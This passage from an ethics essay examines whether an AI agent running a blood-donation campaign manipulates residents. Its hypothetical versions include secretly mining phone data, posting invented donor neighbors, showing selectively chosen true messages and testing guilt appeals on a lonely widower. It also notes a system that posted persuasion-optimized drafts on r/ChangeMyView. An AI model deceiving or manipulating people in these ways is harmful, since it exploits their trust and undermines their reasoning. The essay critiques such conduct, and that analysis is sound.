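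*When is green nudging ethically permissible?* (DesRoches, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) argues that steering people away from harming others is easier to justify than steering them for their own good. Under its criteria, a nudge that reduces environmental harm is permissible if it works, is cost-effective and does more good than harm, counting any loss of autonomy as a harm. A stricter rule against making any nudged person worse off would forbid slightly inconveniencing a few people to prevent a catastrophe.

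This argument is weaker for blood donation, because a resident who stays home during a shortage fails to help people, whereas a factory that pollutes a river harms them. Van den Hoven doubts that preventing harm is enough to justify even flu shots, since a nurse can also protect patients by wearing a mask or staying home when ill, and a vaccination intrudes on her body. She thinks solidarity is a more promising justification, especially combined with a professional duty to patients. Most residents have no such duty, and they can help their neighbors in other ways. The need for blood is a good reason to ask them to donate and to make donating easy, but not a good one for working around a considered refusal.

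Some residents also deserve more caution than others. Shen and colleagues note that influence can be prosocial for a population but paternalistic toward an individual, and that a person's vulnerability can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong. The widower in version E, for example, is easy to push because he is lonely.

### Influence passed on through friends

Suppose the agent invites Tom to give blood because his friends tend to copy him. He goes, finds it easy and tells his friend Carla, who books an appointment. Tom is sincere, and Carla has good reason to trust him. It isn't obvious whether the agent has manipulated her.

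An AI agent may have manipulated people even if the messenger it used was honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated both of them, even though the officer is sincere.

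That chain begins with a lie, but Tom's may not. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) separates whether someone manipulates from whether someone *is manipulated*. He proposes that behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. If the agent made up a shortage and Tom repeated the claim in good faith, the lie would explain Carla's appointment, and she would have been manipulated even though Tom did nothing wrong. If Tom got an honest invitation and enjoyed the visit, it is hard to find any injustice to her.

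Version B is less clear. Searching Carla's phone data to learn that she copies Tom may well be an injustice to her, but the search explains why the agent invited Tom better than it explains why she found him convincing. Whether she was manipulated depends on how directly the search has to explain her being convinced.

It also depends on what Tom knew. In *What's the buzz?*, Matthews and Kennett (2008) discuss people who recommend a product to a friend without mentioning their link to a marketing firm. They argue that friends' openness makes them close but also vulnerable to this, and that exploiting that openness corrupts the friendship. A volunteer who believes in blood donation isn't using his friends to make money. But if the service paid Tom, or told him to bring the subject up on Thursday, Carla would mistake a planned remark for a spontaneous one.

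Tom could fix most of this, but not all of it, by saying, "The blood service asked me to mention it." *Commercializing Social Interaction*, a paper on the ethics of stealth marketing, lists intrusion as a separate problem from deception, and some people would rather have dinner with a friend without being recruited, even if he is open about it.

If Tom doesn't know why the agent chose him, he has a complaint of his own. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well in response to a nudge, but that this raises a different worry, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. The agent relies on Tom's sincere enthusiasm in the same way.

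Relying on people like this can't always be wrong, since restaurants hope that their customers will tell their friends. *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) summarizes work by Jongepier and Wieland on political advertising that offers a way to tell when it is wrong. They argue that campaigns treat people as mere means when they don't care whether those people consent to being used. In version A, the agent tells Tom why it chose him, so he can donate and still decline to be an example to his friends. In version B, he can still refuse to donate, but he can't decline to be an example because he doesn't know the agent is using him as one.

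Carla never consented, and *Online Social Networks and Smoking Cessation*, a research agenda for programs that help people quit, lists the ethics of changing the behavior of people who haven't consented as an open question. Requiring her consent would give her a veto over what Tom talks about, so it seems better to separate what Tom does from what the agent does. Tom needs nobody's permission to describe his morning. But if the agent records whom Carla listens to, times her friends' remarks or tracks her reaction, it is acting on her directly, and she can fairly expect the service to tell her. The service's obligations to the people around the agent's seeds grow as the agent plans further beyond those seeds.

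### When true messages add up to a false picture

An agent can mislead a town by sending only true messages. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates scientists who compare two theories and a propagandist who wants policy makers to believe the wrong one. The propagandist shows policy makers only the real findings that favor the wrong theory, without altering any results or influencing the scientists. In many of the simulations, the policy makers become nearly certain of the wrong theory even though the scientists converge on the right one.

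The same thing could happen with version C's labeled bots. Suppose that donations don't change overall, but by chance they rise on 20 of the town's streets and fall on 20 others. The bots report only the 20 rises, and every post is correct. A resident who takes these streets for a random sample would mistakenly think that donations are rising across the town, because if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of 20 rises in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

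How much a message should change her mind depends on the ratio

P(she sees the message, if the claim is true) / P(she sees the message, if the claim is false).

If she would see the message whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence for the claim. Suppose she reads five posts from real donors who all had a good experience, and wonders whether donors generally do. If the service had picked the five at random, the posts would be good evidence. The chance that all five were happy is about 77% if 95% of donors have a good experience (0.95⁵), but only 3% if half do (0.5⁵), a ratio of about 25. If the agent had instead searched the town's 400 donors for five happy ones, it would have found them in either case, because even if half had a bad experience, 200 had a good one. The ratio for the same five posts would then be 1.

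- **Real donors brought together.** The agent arranges for two of Carla's friends, who have both given blood, to talk to her in the same week. Their accounts are evidence of what donating is like. She goes wrong only if she takes the timing as a sign that donating is catching on among her friends, and they could prevent that by telling her who arranged it.
- **Real donors selectively shown.** The agent shows her only the donors most likely to impress her. McGeveran (2009), in *Disclosure, Endorsement, and Identity in Social Marketing*, describes a commercial version, in which a message features an ordinary customer and goes to that customer's friends. It implies an endorsement and can reveal what the customer bought. For a blood drive, the donors would need to agree, and Carla would need to know how the agent had picked them.
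- **Invented donors.** The agent can post these even if nobody has given blood, so they are no evidence of anything. They are no worse than carefully selected real donors as a guide to how common good experiences are. But the real donors did at least have the experience they describe, and Carla can ask them about it.

Nagatsu (2015), in *Social Nudges*, gives the best defense of using social proof in a campaign. He points out that many people are conditional cooperators, who will do their share if they expect enough others to do theirs, so what others do gives them a real reason to act. His example is "Don't Mess with Texas", a campaign against littering. Visible roadside litter fell by 72% in its first six years, though that figure alone can't show how much the campaign contributed. He argues that if the campaign worked by making Texans expect each other to stop littering, it worked through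 their reasoning. He is less comfortable with cues that give no reason, such as a warm drink that makes people see others as more sociable.

This argument is convincing as long as the expectation is accurate. If a campaign announces that everyone is donating in the hope of making it true, the first people to respond act on a falsehood, and if the campaign falls short, they have joined a common effort that never existed. Blood donation also fits the argument less well than littering does, because patients need a donation most when few other people are giving. A resident who waits for others can appeal to fairness, but she can't claim that her donation would be useless without theirs.

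An agent that scores messages only by how many donors they bring in could give people a false picture without anyone planning it. If it has 100 true messages, and the five most effective work by making donation seem more common than it is, it will end up sending those five. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason is as useful to them as a good one. The agent treats reasons the same way. The system on r/ChangeMyView came close to this when it posted whichever draft won its tournament.

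The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that such a system is manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This is probably the most useful standard for a blood service, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether software has intentions. Taking enough care involves more than checking that each message is true. The service could ask 100 residents how many of their neighbors give blood. If those who had seen the campaign said 30% and the rest said 5%, the service would know that its true messages were misleading people.

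### Who may set a target for a town

The blood service knows how much blood the hospitals need, so it can reasonably set a target, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much pressure people should face to reach it. A target for the whole town also doesn't account for who bears the burden. An agent can find 400 new donors by persuading people of all kinds or by pressuring the 400 who find it hardest to say no.

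One test, publicity, is whether the service could announce its method in advance and defend it to the people it affects. Sunstein holds that when officials design how people make choices, their methods should be transparent and open to public scrutiny. Openness needn't reduce support much either. In *Healthcare workers' acceptability of influenza vaccination nudges*, workers tended to be more accepting of nudges they were aware of, especially if they approved of vaccination themselves. The link with prior approval also calls for caution, since people who already share the goal are the easiest to satisfy.

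A blood donation service has to be able to defend its method to the people it burdens, including those who are too ill to donate. Being able to announce the method isn't enough, because a majority might even vote to publish a list of people who haven't given blood.

People also need a way to object or to leave. Marianna Capasso, whose argument Jongepier and Klenk summarize, argues that the main problem with digital nudges is both that they are hard to see and that they put people under someone else's control without a democratic way to contest it. An unsubscribe link helps, but it doesn't stop pressure from neighbors. Van den Hoven gives the example of a hospital where vaccinated staff wear a red dot on their name tags. Anyone may refuse the vaccine, but patients could then refuse treatment from nurses without a dot. She prefers a banner that vaccinated staff sign illegibly, which shows support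 without exposing anyone. Donor badges at a blood drive would create the same problem as the red dot.

Someone must also be able to stop the campaign if it goes wrong. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (Straub and Burton, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users went on to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. A well-intentioned intervention can evidently still cause harm, and the harm can spread through a network without anyone noticing. The paper recommends rules for stopping early, small pilots in which users say whether something feels intrusive, complaint procedures, and juries of randomly chosen users to review proposals.

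These measures were designed for academic research, as a supplement to ethics boards, but a blood service could adopt them too. It could ask a jury of 15 randomly chosen residents to review the agent's methods and give them the power to suspend it. The jurors couldn't consent for their neighbors, and the residents who most distrust the service might decline to take part. But a jury can review the whole campaign, which no resident can see from her own messages. Nobody can get individual consent for influence that passes between friends, so a jury's permission may be the best available substitute.

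### The objection that everyone is steered already

A defender of the agent could reply that these tests assume a neutral starting point that doesn't exist, because feeds and advertisers already steer people. Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever designs a menu or a form can't avoid influencing choices, so they might as well do it for people's benefit.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify adding more on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. This doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

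The example is less effective against the point about advertisers, because they push people deliberately. But that doesn't entitle the blood service to do the same. The service might be justified in pushing back if someone were pushing residents not to donate, as anti-vaccine campaigns push people not to get vaccinated. But hardly anyone campaigns against giving blood, and even if someone did, the service should usually try an honest reply first.

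The objection succeeds where someone has to make a choice. A website that lists local events must put something first, and putting the blood drive there seems fine. But nobody has to search phone records, invent neighbors or test whether guilt works on a widower. If the service did none of these things, residents would avoid those influences, though many others would remain.

### The five versions compared

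The table applies these tests, then the four main accounts of manipulation, to the five versions of the blood drive. "Selective" refers to bots in version C that report only the good news.

| | A: open invitations | B: secret search | C: labeled bots | D: fake neighbors | E: tailored appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the social proof real evidence? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless selective | No | Depends on the appeal |
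| Could the service announce and defend it? | Yes | Hard to defend | Yes, unless selective | No | Hard to defend |
| Can people object or leave? | Yes | Not to a search they don't know about | Yes | No | They can stop the messages but can't see the trials |
| Could an outsider check it? | Yes, by asking the seeds | Only from the agent's records | Yes, against donation figures | Only by exposing the bots | Only from the agent's records |
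| Manipulative as hidden influence? | No | Yes | If selective | Yes | Yes, because of the hidden trials |
| Manipulative as indifference to reasons? | Depends on the agent's limits | Depends on the agent's limits | Depends on the agent's limits | Yes | Yes, unless strictly limited |
| Manipulative as causing faulty states? | No | Probably not | If selective | Yes | If the emotion is out of proportion |
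| Manipulative as bypassing reason? | No | No | Probably not | Not on a strict reading | For some appeals |

The accounts differ even on version D. A resident who reads ten invented posts and concludes that donating is painless has reasoned sensibly from false information, so the posts aren't manipulation under a strict bypassing account. This is a good reason not to rely on that account alone.

The dispute in version B is over whether a secret search is manipulative if everything the invitation says about donating is true. It is manipulative on the hidden-influence account, but probably not on Noggle's, unless the service *wants* residents to believe that everyone got the same invitation.

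Disclosure divides the accounts on version E. Telling the widower about the trials would satisfy the hidden-influence account, but not necessarily Klenk's.

Klenk's account is also the only one of the four under which version A can count as manipulative. Under that account, two towns could receive the same truthful invitation, and it would be manipulative only in the town whose agent was ready to replace it with a lie.
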